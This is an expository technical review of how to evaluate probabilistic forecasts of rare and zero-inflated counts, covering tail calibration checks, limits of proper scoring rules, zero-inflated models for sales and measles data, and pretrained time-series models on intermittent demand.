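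To check a set of forecasts, the evaluator chooses a threshold and divides the number of outcomes above it by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities. If this occurrence ratio is below 1, the forecasts overstate the risk. The evaluator then plots the excess PIT values in a histogram or against the uniform distribution. A combined plot shows, for each $u$, the number of excess PIT values up to $u$ divided by the same sum of probabilities. The curve lies close to the diagonal at high thresholds if the forecast is tail-calibrated.

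Allen and colleagues prove that auto-calibration implies the corresponding form of tail calibration, but uniformity of the ordinary PIT does not. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2, with equal probability. The PIT values are exactly uniform, but at a threshold of 0.9, the average forecast exceedance probability is 0.30 and the true probability is 0.10.

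Errors can also cancel in the tail itself. Another of their forecasters overstates every high exceedance probability by half on some occasions and understates it by half on the others, yet passes both unconditional checks. To find such errors, the evaluator has to group the forecasts by information available beforehand, such as whether a country was already at war, and repeat the checks in each group. This leaves even fewer extreme outcomes per check.

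In their main simulation, Allen and colleagues drew each outcome from an exponential distribution whose rate varied, so the outcomes taken together had a heavy tail. With a million outcomes, the ideal and climatological forecasters both passed the unconditional check, while an extremist forecaster that multiplied the scale by 1.4 failed at every threshold. When they divided the cases into three groups by the true rate, only the ideal forecaster passed. The climatological forecaster failed because it predicted the right overall frequency of extremes but did not account for when they were more likely.

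### The rainfall test

Allen and colleagues then evaluated 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared a weather model's 51 simulations, a smoothed version of those simulations, and two statistical corrections, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

The logistic correction had an average CRPS about 1% better than the other correction's, so an evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen it. However, its tail was too light, and its forecasts of heavy rain were badly miscalibrated.

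Allen and colleagues conclude that the extreme value version was tail calibrated, but their own p-values support this less clearly:

| Threshold | Approximate percentile | Occurrence p-value | Severity p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 97th | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 99th | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 99.5th | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At each threshold, one of the two tests rejects the forecast at the 5% level, although the result at 15 mm would not be significant after correcting for the two tests. The tests also assume that forecast–outcome pairs are independent, but neighbouring stations share storms, so the p-values are probably too small. In the supplement, with a separate high threshold for each station, the excess PIT values were not uniform for any of the three methods shown. There is strong evidence that the extreme value version was better than the logistic one, but no strong evidence that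 its tail was correct.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the occurrence and severity checks to forecasts of heat records.

### What changes for counts

Allen and colleagues assume continuous forecasts but explain how to randomise the PIT for others. For counts of at least $r$, the randomised excess PIT is

$$z = \frac{F(y-1)-F(r-1)+v f(y)}{1-F(r-1)}, \qquad y\ge r,$$

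with $v$ uniform between 0 and 1. Setting $r=1$ gives the PIT for positive counts. As with the ordinary PIT, the evaluator can also average over $v$ and find critical values by simulation.

Many excesses are tied. The table shows what an evaluator would find for the negative binomial forecast of the artificial series.

| Threshold $r$ | Occurrence ratio | Expected counts of at least $r$ in 20 years | Share of them exactly $r$ | Forecast share exactly $r$ |
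|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 | 6.4 | 49% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 65% | 24% |
| 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 70% | 23% |

The occurrence ratio falls towards zero as the threshold rises, correctly showing that the forecast tail is too heavy. But it is clearly below one only at thresholds that 20 years of data rarely reach. At a threshold of 8, the severity check could in principle find the error, since about half the excesses should be eights and the forecast implies a quarter. With only six observations, though, this means expecting about three eights instead of one or two.

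With a Poisson tail, raising the threshold makes ties more common because the probabilities fall ever faster. In the limit, almost every count that reaches the threshold equals it, so the severity check can no longer detect a wrong forecast. If the truth is Poisson with mean 5 and the forecast is Poisson with mean 6, both distributions put almost all their probability at or above a high threshold on the threshold itself. The randomised PIT then approaches uniformity, and the error shows only in the occurrence ratio. With a heavy tail, such as that of war deaths, ties become rarer as the threshold rises, and the continuous theory is a better approximation.

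Structural zeros cause another difficulty, because the conditional definition of tail calibration assumes that every case has the same largest possible outcome. A cancelled flight can't have bookings, so its largest possible count is zero. The definition also doesn't cover the informed forecaster of the artificial series, who correctly gives some periods no chance of an event. The evaluator can check the unconditional version or remove the periods in which events were impossible. The all-zero forecast fails even the unconditional definition, because the denominator of its occurrence ratio is zero.

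### Why expected scores cannot identify the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can guarantee even a small minimum penalty for the wrong kind of tail. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a proper score to identify the forecaster with the right tail, even though the alternative, checking calibration at each threshold, is laborious.

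Let $G$ be the true distribution and $H$ one with a heavier tail. A forecaster issues the mixture $F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda H$. However small $\lambda$ is, the contribution of $H$ eventually dominates, so the mixture has the wrong kind of tail. If $S(F,G)$ is the expected penalty for forecasting $F$ when the truth is $G$, then

$$0 \le S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(G,H)-S(H,H)\big].$$

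The argument is short:

1. If outcomes followed the mixture, the expected penalty would be a weighted average, $S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)=(1-\lambda)S(F_\lambda,G)+\lambda S(F_\lambda,H)$.
2. Because the score is proper, $S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)\le S(G,F_\lambda)$ and $S(H,H)\le S(F_\lambda,H)$.
3. Writing $S(G,F_\lambda)$ as a weighted average too, and rearranging, gives the bound.

The bracket does not depend on $\lambda$, so as long as it is finite, a forecaster can make the penalty as small as desired through the choice of $\lambda$ while keeping the wrong tail. Threshold-weighted scores are proper, so the result applies to them too.

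For the artificial series, suppose $H$ assigns probability $k^{-1.5}$ to counts of at least $k$, so that its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. With $\lambda=0.001$, the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million to 100 or more events, while the true probability is about $10^{-91}$. This raises the expected CRPS from 0.850 by less than a millionth. The log score is almost as insensitive, because the mixture assigns every count at least 99.9% of its true probability, so its penalty for any count exceeds the ideal forecaster's by at most about 0.001.

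Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb consider properties, such as the largest possible outcome, for which a mixture of two distributions takes the larger of their two values. Suppose a scoring rule gave the best expected score only to the correct value. As the weight $\lambda$ on the distribution with the larger value rises from 0 to 1, the expected scores of the two values change gradually and must be equal at some point in between. But the larger value is correct for every $\lambda$ above zero, so it should score strictly better there, and no such rule can exist.

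Waghmare and Ziegel's summary of the result, that proper scoring rules cannot assess tail properties, is too broad if "tail" includes events above a fixed threshold. A strictly proper score penalises a wrong probability of 15 or more events, and the quantile score can evaluate a 99.9% quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want a high quantile and need the shape of the tail only to extrapolate to it. They add that scores for such quantities may vary so much that samples of practical size are too small.

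### Responses to the result

Using several scores does not avoid the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of proper scores always separated the truth from every heavier-tailed forecast by some minimum amount, its penalties would be unbounded when the roles were reversed and the heavier-tailed distribution was the truth. They conclude that such a collection could at best show whether a tail is right or wrong, and could not usefully rank imperfect forecasts.

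Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already found the problem for the weighted CRPS. They also showed that forecasts with very different errors can have the same expected ordinary CRPS. In one of their examples, the true 99.9% quantile is 10.0. By their formula, forecasts that put it at 4.1 and 20.8 both have an expected CRPS of about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution.

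Taillardat and colleagues proposed looking at the distribution of CRPS values instead of their average. When an outcome $y$ is very large, the CRPS is approximately $y$ minus a constant that depends on the forecast. For a climatological forecaster, who always issues the same distribution, the CRPS values in extreme periods therefore have the same kind of tail as the outcomes. An informed forecaster's values should follow a different distribution, because the forecasts change with the risk. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for excesses over a high threshold, to the large outcomes and measure how far the forecaster's CRPS values depart from it. Their index is 0 for the climatological forecaster and at most 1.

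For six-hour rainfall in France, methods with an explicit model of extremes had a higher index than the others. But in the simulations, an extremist forecaster who overstated every risk had the highest index. Taillardat and colleagues therefore require forecasts to be auto-calibrated before the comparison. This requirement is a serious limitation for rare counts, because an evaluator who could establish auto-calibration in the far tail would already have solved most of the problem of testing the tail's calibration.

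*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) normalises the largest observations, applies proper scores to them, and uses the results to rank heavy-tailed forecasts. The method still needs enough large observations to score, and it doesn't cover light tails such as the Poisson's.

In principle, tail calibration identifies the mixture's error because the mixture's occurrence ratio tends to zero. But the mixture gives a count of 20 or more a probability of 0.000011, so an evaluator would need about 22,000 years of monthly data without such a count to reject the mixture. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that any practical check has to use finite thresholds, so it cannot reach the limit in the definition.

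### When the forecast is a thousand draws

Submitting a forecast as random draws further limits what can be tested. If an event has a forecast probability of one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 draws contains it, and its absence is compatible with any probability up to about 0.3%. For the negative binomial forecaster, an average of 3.6 of the 1,000 draws would be 15 or more, with a standard error of 1.9, so a single submission gives only a rough estimate of that probability.

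This noise affects the occurrence ratio less because the ratio adds the forecast probabilities over all periods. Over 820 months, the negative binomial forecaster would submit about 3,000 draws of 15 or more. The noise affects the severity check more because Allen and colleagues' definition sets the excess PIT to 1 when a count passes the threshold and none of that month's draws does. The ideal forecaster would have no draw of 15 or more in 96% of submissions, so its tail would look too light.

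Zero inflation makes this worse because, when the chance of an event is 0.4%, only about four of the 1,000 draws describe how large an event might be. Contest organisers could instead ask for the probability of an event and 1,000 draws of its size given that it happens. They could also ask directly for the probabilities of exceeding a few high thresholds.

The VIEWS organisers asked for neither, and they chose a 90% interval to avoid relying on the most extreme draws. Their binned log score does not distinguish a forecast of 1,001 deaths from one of 100,000. The CRPS does, but it can evaluate only the draws that a team submitted.

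Smoothing the draws gives a probability to every large count, but the evaluator then tests the smoothing method along with the forecast. In the rainfall study, smoothing the 51 simulations improved calibration in the tail but seemed to worsen it overall.

### Which claims about the tail can data support?

Data can support a claim about a threshold that several separate events have exceeded. They can also limit the probability of an event that has never happened to at most about $3/n$ per period after $n$ independent periods. After 20 years of monthly data, that limit is 1.2% a month, so the record is compatible with a forecast of one in a thousand and also with a forecast of one in a million.

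Forecast probabilities beyond the observed range depend on the model. Suppose two forecasters agree that a month has a 1% chance of at least 100 deaths and a 0.25% chance of at least 200. One assumes that the probability falls to a quarter whenever the death toll doubles, and the other assumes that it falls to a quarter with every additional 100 deaths. The first gives 1,000 or more deaths a chance of one in 10,000, and the second gives about one in 26 million. If no such month occurred, it would take about 2,500 years of monthly data to reject the first forecast at the 5% level.

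Extreme value theory supports some extrapolations over others because the excesses of many continuous distributions over a high threshold approach a generalised Pareto form. But the forecaster must still estimate its shape from the few largest observations, and Poisson and negative binomial tails do not converge to this form because ties persist however high the threshold. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) concerns correcting tails after a model has been fitted, but no correction can provide evidence about event sizes that have never occurred.

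Forecasters should therefore state the highest threshold that several independent events have passed and label the probabilities beyond it as extrapolations. A relief agency may still need those probabilities to plan for a war larger than any on record. It can compare plans under several plausible tails and prefer a plan that works reasonably well under all of them.

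## Do zero-inflated models forecast sales and disease counts better than simpler ones?

A separate model for zeros slightly improved forecasts of measles cases, but did worse than a negative binomial model on demand for car parts. The share of zeros in a series is not a reliable sign that it needs a separate model for them, because an ordinary count distribution also produces many zeros when its mean is low or its variance is high. The forecaster should first check whether a negative binomial already accounts for the zeros.

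### Why many zeros are not enough

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) gives the mean, variance and share of zeros in daily sales of six pasta products at one US supermarket. The last two columns of the table give the share of zeros in a Poisson distribution with the same mean and a negative binomial with the same mean and variance.

| Product | Mean | Variance | Days without a sale | Poisson | Negative binomial |
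|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.7% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 53.6% |
| E | 2.4 | 5.5 | 19.2% | 9.1% | 21.4% |
| D | 3.2 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 4.1% | 17.2% |
| B | 9.6 | 30.2 | 1.6% | below 0.01% | 0.6% |
| C | 9.5 | 27.4 | 1.2% | below 0.01% | 0.5% |

The four products with the most zeros have slightly fewer zeros than the negative binomial implies. Only the two best-selling products have more than it implies, and they went unsold on about one day in 70. An empty shelf or a closed store could explain those days.

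This comparison is rough, partly because the mean and variance of product F are heavily rounded. Price changes and differences between weekdays also contribute to the variances. A model that accounts for them leaves less variance for the negative binomial to explain, and may then need some extra zeros.

In measles data, too, the number of zeros was not a reliable guide to zero inflation. Lu and Meyer (2022), in *A zero-inflated endemic-epidemic model with an application to measles time series*, modelled cases in the 16 German states over 364 two-week periods from 2005 to 2018. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania had no cases in 340 periods and Saarland had none in 341, but in their model Saarland was among the five states with the most zero inflation and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania was among the two with the least.

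The difference comes from the nonzero counts. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania had only 36 cases in 14 years, so a Poisson distribution with the same mean would already give about 330 zeros. Saarland had 55 cases, and the corresponding Poisson distribution would give 313 zeros. Lu and Meyer suggest that Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania needs little zero inflation because its counts were consistently low, without large outbreaks.

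### A simulation with extra zeros and one without

King and Kowal (2021), in *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*, simulated 30 series of 200 periods from a zero-inflated Poisson distribution. The Poisson mean started between 5 and 15 and drifted slowly, and the chance of an extra zero was between 10% and 30%. They capped counts at 24, the maximum possible in data such as the number of hours per day in which pollution exceeds a limit.

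A negative binomial cannot reproduce such a series. With a Poisson mean of 10 and a 20% chance of an extra zero, the counts have mean 8 and variance 24. A negative binomial with that mean and variance has zeros in only 1.2% of periods. With the same mean, it would need a variance of about 114, nearly five times too large, to reach 20%. The series has far fewer zeros than pasta products A and F, but almost no counts of one or two between its zeros and its larger counts.

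King and Kowal's own model has no explicit zero-inflation component. It produces a count in three steps:

1. A hidden, normally distributed variable follows a level that changes over time.
2. A transformation, estimated from past counts, gives this variable roughly the same distribution as the data.
3. The model rounds the result down to a whole number, and turns every negative value into zero.

For each series, King and Kowal made 50 forecasts one period ahead and tested whether the randomised PIT values were uniform. The warped model with the estimated transformation was well calibrated. The test rejected the Poisson and negative binomial models on almost every series, even though both had a mean that changed over time. The warped model's log score was on average about 30% better than the Poisson model's.

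In a second simulation, the counts were Poisson with a mean that depended on the previous count and the previous mean. The long-run average was 1.5, which implies that about a third of the counts were zero. That is more than in the first simulation, but the changing mean was enough to explain the zeros. The Poisson model was calibrated on nearly all the series, and its log scores were similar to those of the warped model.

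The negative binomial model did worse than all the others in this second test, but King and Kowal had left its dispersion parameter at the software's default value instead of estimating it. A negative binomial approaches a Poisson distribution as the dispersion shrinks, so a properly fitted one should have come close to the Poisson model's score. The simulations are therefore strong evidence against a Poisson forecast of zero-inflated data, but they did not test the negative binomial fairly. They also included no competing model with an explicit zero component, so they cannot show whether the warped model is better than an ordinary zero-inflated one.

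### Slow-moving car parts

Snyder, Ord and Beaumont compared a hurdle model with a negative binomial in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (2010), later published in a journal as *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories* (2012). They used monthly demand for 1,046 parts from a US car manufacturer, fitting each model to 45 months and testing it on the next six.

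They tried three distributions: the Poisson, the negative binomial and a hurdle model in which the size of a positive demand is one plus a Poisson count. In some versions the mean was constant. In others it moved with the latest demand, either drifting freely or tending to return to a long-run value. The freely drifting mean follows exponential smoothing,

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-a)\,\mu_t + a\,y_t,$$

where $a$ controls how quickly the forecast responds. The hurdle model updated its probability of a demand in the same way.

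The negative binomial with a changing mean did best on both the log score and the CRPS. Whether the mean drifted freely made little difference. The hurdle model did worse, and Snyder and colleagues report a similar result for a zero-inflated Poisson model in earlier experiments on the same data. The all-zero forecast had the lowest average absolute error for individual months, but it would leave the manufacturer with no safety stock of any part.

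The average gap between months with demand was 2.5 months, so about 60% of months had none. The variance averaged 1.9 times the mean. If the average positive demand was 2.1 parts, as in the wider dataset, a Poisson distribution with the same mean would have zeros in 43% of months, and a negative binomial with the same mean and variance would have them in 55%. The negative binomial therefore accounts for most of the extra zeros without a separate component for them.

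The hurdle model also had a handicap unrelated to zeros. It treats the size of a demand as one plus a Poisson count, which always has a variance smaller than its mean, so it allows for few unusually large orders. It also had to use the same value of $a$ for the probability of a demand and for its size. A hurdle model with negative binomial sizes might have done better. The average scores cannot separate these explanations because they combine errors in predicting whether a part sells with errors in predicting how many sell.

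Snyder and colleagues also used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, to choose a model for each part. They selected a constant mean for about 60% of the parts this way, but choosing part by part gave worse forecasts than using a negative binomial with a changing mean for all of them. It is difficult to choose reliably between models for a single part with only 45 monthly counts, many of them zero.

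The results do not cover the slowest-selling parts. Snyder and colleagues required at least ten months with demand, and some demand in both the first and the last 15 months, which excluded 1,463 of the 2,509 complete series. They note that including the excluded series would have moved the CRPS results in favour of the all-zero forecast.

### Supermarket sales

Kolassa applied the randomised PIT and proper scores to retail forecasting, comparing models with and without explanatory variables on two datasets of daily sales. He also argued that common accuracy measures based on absolute errors are inherently unsuitable for counts. For the car parts, for example, a forecast of no demand scored best on such a measure.

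Berry and West checked the two parts of their forecasts separately. Their dynamic count mixture model combines the probability of any sale with a distribution for the number sold. Both change over time and depend on price and the day of the week. After fitting the model to a year of data, they forecast sales for each of the next 14 days, and repeated this every day for a year.

For product A, which went unsold on about half of all days, the forecast chance of a sale ranged from 30% to 80%. Berry and West divided this range into ten bins and found that the observed frequencies agreed well with the forecasts. But with only about 36 days per bin in a year of data, the frequency in a typical bin is uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction, so the check could have missed moderate errors.

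The one-day-ahead 50% intervals for product A covered about 57% of outcomes. Berry and West call this slight over-coverage, but an ideal forecaster's intervals also cover more than their nominal share of outcomes when zeros are common.

The forecasts for Product B, which sold almost every day, had a more serious problem. Their probabilities of zero sales were well calibrated, but their intervals covered too few outcomes at 1, 7 and 14 days ahead, and the PIT values indicated that their tails were too light. The model did not account for the occasional days when sales rose above 40.

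Berry and West corrected this by adding an independent random effect to the logarithm of each day's average sales. They set its variance to four times the model's existing uncertainty about that average, based on the first year of data. In the second year, coverage improved substantially and the PIT values came much closer to uniform. The improvement came entirely from the distribution of sizes. These checks did not include a model without a separate zero part. Judging from the table above, a negative binomial with the same changing mean might have predicted product A's zeros about as well.

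The M5 Uncertainty competition of 2020 tested sales forecasts on a much larger scale. Teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for the next 28 days by giving nine quantiles, at the levels 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%. The organisers divided the average quantile score $\rho_\tau$ by the typical change from one day to the next in the product's own past:

$$\text{SPL}_\tau = \frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\rho_\tau(y_t,q_t)}{\frac1{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

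Here $n$ is the number of past days and $h$ is 28. The scaling lets the organisers average over products that sell in very different quantities. It does not affect the ranking of forecasts for one product, since the denominator is the same for every team.

The choice of quantile levels affects the ranking. In the artificial series, the average quantile score over the nine M5 levels, before scaling, is 0.301 for the ideal forecaster, 0.309 for the negative binomial, 0.407 for the Poisson and 0.500 for the all-zero forecaster. The CRPS, which weights all levels equally, ranked the all-zero forecaster ahead of the Poisson. The M5 measure reverses this order because two of its nine levels are above 97%, where a forecast of zero is heavily penalized. However, for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days, the correct quantiles at the lowest five levels are all zero, so only the other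 four levels can distinguish between good forecasts.

### Measles, influenza and norovirus

Lu and Meyer give the clearest evidence in favour of a zero component. They started from an established model of infectious disease in which the expected number of cases has two parts, one proportional to the previous period's cases and one representing infections from elsewhere. Both parts vary with the season and with vaccination coverage. They then added a probability of an extra zero, which depends on the state and the previous count.

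They tested nine models on forecasts one period ahead over the last four years, which makes 1,664 forecasts. The table pairs negative binomial models with their zero-inflated versions. In the last two rows, infection rates also differ between states, as does the chance of an extra zero in the zero-inflated versions.

| Model | Log score | CRPS | Squared error | Worst log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
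| Poisson | 1.71 | 1.20 | 17.71 | 8.51 |
| Negative binomial | 1.36 | 1.22 | 15.89 | 3.85 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 1.36 | 1.18 | 15.47 | 3.86 |
| Negative binomial, states differ | 1.35 | 1.19 | 15.86 | 4.06 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial, states differ | 1.33 | 1.13 | 17.21 | 4.04 |

Replacing the Poisson model with a negative binomial improved the log score by 0.35, although the negative binomial model also had a more detailed seasonal pattern. Adding zero inflation to the better negative binomial model improved the log score by a further 0.02 and the CRPS by 5%. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in log score. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because Lu and Meyer compared every model with the one that had performed best on the same forecasts.

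The fitted parameters suggest that zero inflation helped because some states, such as Thuringia, had long quiet periods and a few large outbreaks. A negative binomial can produce the quiet periods only with a very large dispersion, which also applies during outbreaks. The largest dispersion estimate was 10.3 without state-specific zero inflation and 3.4 with it. For a negative binomial with a mean of ten cases, a dispersion of 10.3 implies a 64% chance of no cases, compared with 35% for a dispersion of 3.4.

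The zero-inflated model can assign extra zeros to quiet periods and remove them when an outbreak begins, which it could not do if the probability of an extra zero were constant. Each additional case in one period reduced the odds of an extra zero in the next by 56%.

Despite this improvement, the best zero-inflated model had a higher squared error than the matching negative binomial model, so its mean forecasts were worse. The two models' worst log scores were almost the same, so there is no sign that the zero-inflated model handled the most surprising counts better. Lu and Meyer did not report PIT histograms, and their results do not establish whether the forecast probabilities of zero were calibrated.

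Held and Meyer used the same family of models without zero inflation. On weekly influenza-like illness in Switzerland, where counts are large, the negative binomial model had an average log score of 7.71 one week ahead, compared with 8.06 for a forecast based only on the same calendar week in earlier years. Letting the mean change in response to recent cases therefore improved the average log score by 0.35, many times the gain from zero inflation in the measles study.

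That advantage disappeared at longer horizons. For forecasts up to 30 weeks ahead, the historical forecast scored 8.86 and the negative binomial model 9.25. These figures come from only four seasons, but recent cases probably help little in predicting an epidemic half a year later.

Held and Meyer also forecast norovirus cases in Berlin for six age groups. Children aged 5 to 14 had only about 1.25 reported cases a week, so weeks without a case must have been common. They compared four negative binomial models that differed only in how infections passed between age groups. The model that fitted the first four seasons best was not the best in the fifth, although the difference was tiny (a log score of 2.391 against 2.385). An advantage as small as the one from zero inflation in the measles data could easily change from one season to the next.

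### Pretrained time series models

Since 2023, several companies and research groups have trained large neural networks on many time series at once, so that a user can apply them to a new series without further fitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of these models had a lower quantile loss than every statistical and neural baseline listed for GIFT-Eval, a widely used general benchmark. But *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) found that only 24% of the benchmark's forecast windows were at least 40% zeros.

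Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested five pretrained models, including TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on simulated intermittent demand. Each period had a 30% chance of a demand, whose size was one plus a Poisson count with mean 4. The models forecast the next 12 periods from histories of four lengths, ranging from 24 to 200 periods, with 200 series of each length. The table gives the range of average results over the four lengths, scaled by the typical change between periods (lower is better).

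| Forecast | Quantile loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the series' own past | 0.282–0.314 | not applicable |
| iETS, a model with a separate occurrence part | 0.283–0.306 | not given |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.288–0.325 | 0.683–0.780 |
| Four other pretrained models | 0.289–0.328 | 0.678–0.786 |
| Automatic ARIMA with normal intervals | 0.341–0.380 | 0.924–0.996 |
| All-zero | 0.334–0.359 | 0.668–0.718 |

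The quantile loss is the average over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. For the all-zero forecast, it equals half the absolute error, because a forecast of zero has a loss of $\tau y$ at level $\tau$ when the observed count is $y$, and the nine levels average one half.

TimesFM-3 did slightly worse than using the quantiles of the past data, but little improvement on those quantiles was possible. The true distribution would score roughly 0.281 to 0.302, about 16% better than the all-zero forecast, and the past quantiles were already close to that. Ebrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the past quantiles, since demand was independent from one period to the next and there was no pattern for a neural network to find.

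A zero component helped on this series. The iETS model, which forecasts separately whether a demand occurs, did as well as the quantiles of past demand, while a negative binomial fitted to each series did worse. The negative binomial predicts too few zeros, as in King and Kowal's first simulation, where the true share of zeros is 70% but a negative binomial with the correct mean and variance gives 52%.

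A forecast of all zeros had the lowest absolute error, so the pretrained models' low absolute errors are not a sign of skill. TimesFM-3's point forecast is its median, which is near zero when most outcomes are zero. Ebrahim and colleagues calculate that a company that set its stock by this forecast would persistently run out. Using the average of the nine quantiles instead removed almost all of the bias.

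Evidence about calibration is weaker. Over all nine kinds of simulated series, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes, depending on the length of the series. This overall coverage is a poor measure of calibration for intermittent demand, where the correct 80% interval runs from 0 to 6 and covers 93.6% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered at most 92.1% on any kind of series, so they must have covered less than the correct ones for intermittent demand.

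In 32% to 46% of forecast periods on these series, TimesFM-3 also put a higher quantile below a lower one, which no probability distribution allows. This almost never happened on the other series. Ebrahim and colleagues sorted the quantiles before scoring them. The model also gives no quantile above 90%, so it doesn't directly forecast rare large demands.

The tests on real series are about predicting which days will have a sale. Schoess and von Wangenheim gave 12 pretrained models a year of daily data and ranked the next 64 days by each model's point forecasts. One of their five datasets consisted of M5 products with at least 40% zeros, and 64.1% of the days they scored had no sales. They measured how well each ranking put days with sales first, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

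On the M5 data, a simple reference forecast, such as the product's usual weekly pattern, scored 0.043. The median pretrained model scored 0.005 lower and the best one 0.013 higher. Using the median as the forecast is again part of the problem, because it is zero whether the chance of a sale is 1% or 49%. Averaging the quantiles instead improved the ranking for most of the models that report a median.

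The networks also contained information that was missing from their point forecasts. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained simple linear classifiers on the internal values of six models to predict whether each day would have a sale. The classifiers ranked days better than the models' own point forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons. On the M5 data, the best classifier scored 0.033 above the reference.

A model can rank well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a study by Adler and colleagues in which the calibration error of five pretrained models grew with the length of the forecast, but the study's six public datasets were not chosen for having many zeros. A retailer who wants to use a pretrained model for slow-moving products should therefore first compare its predicted probabilities of a sale with past sales, and recalibrate them if necessary.
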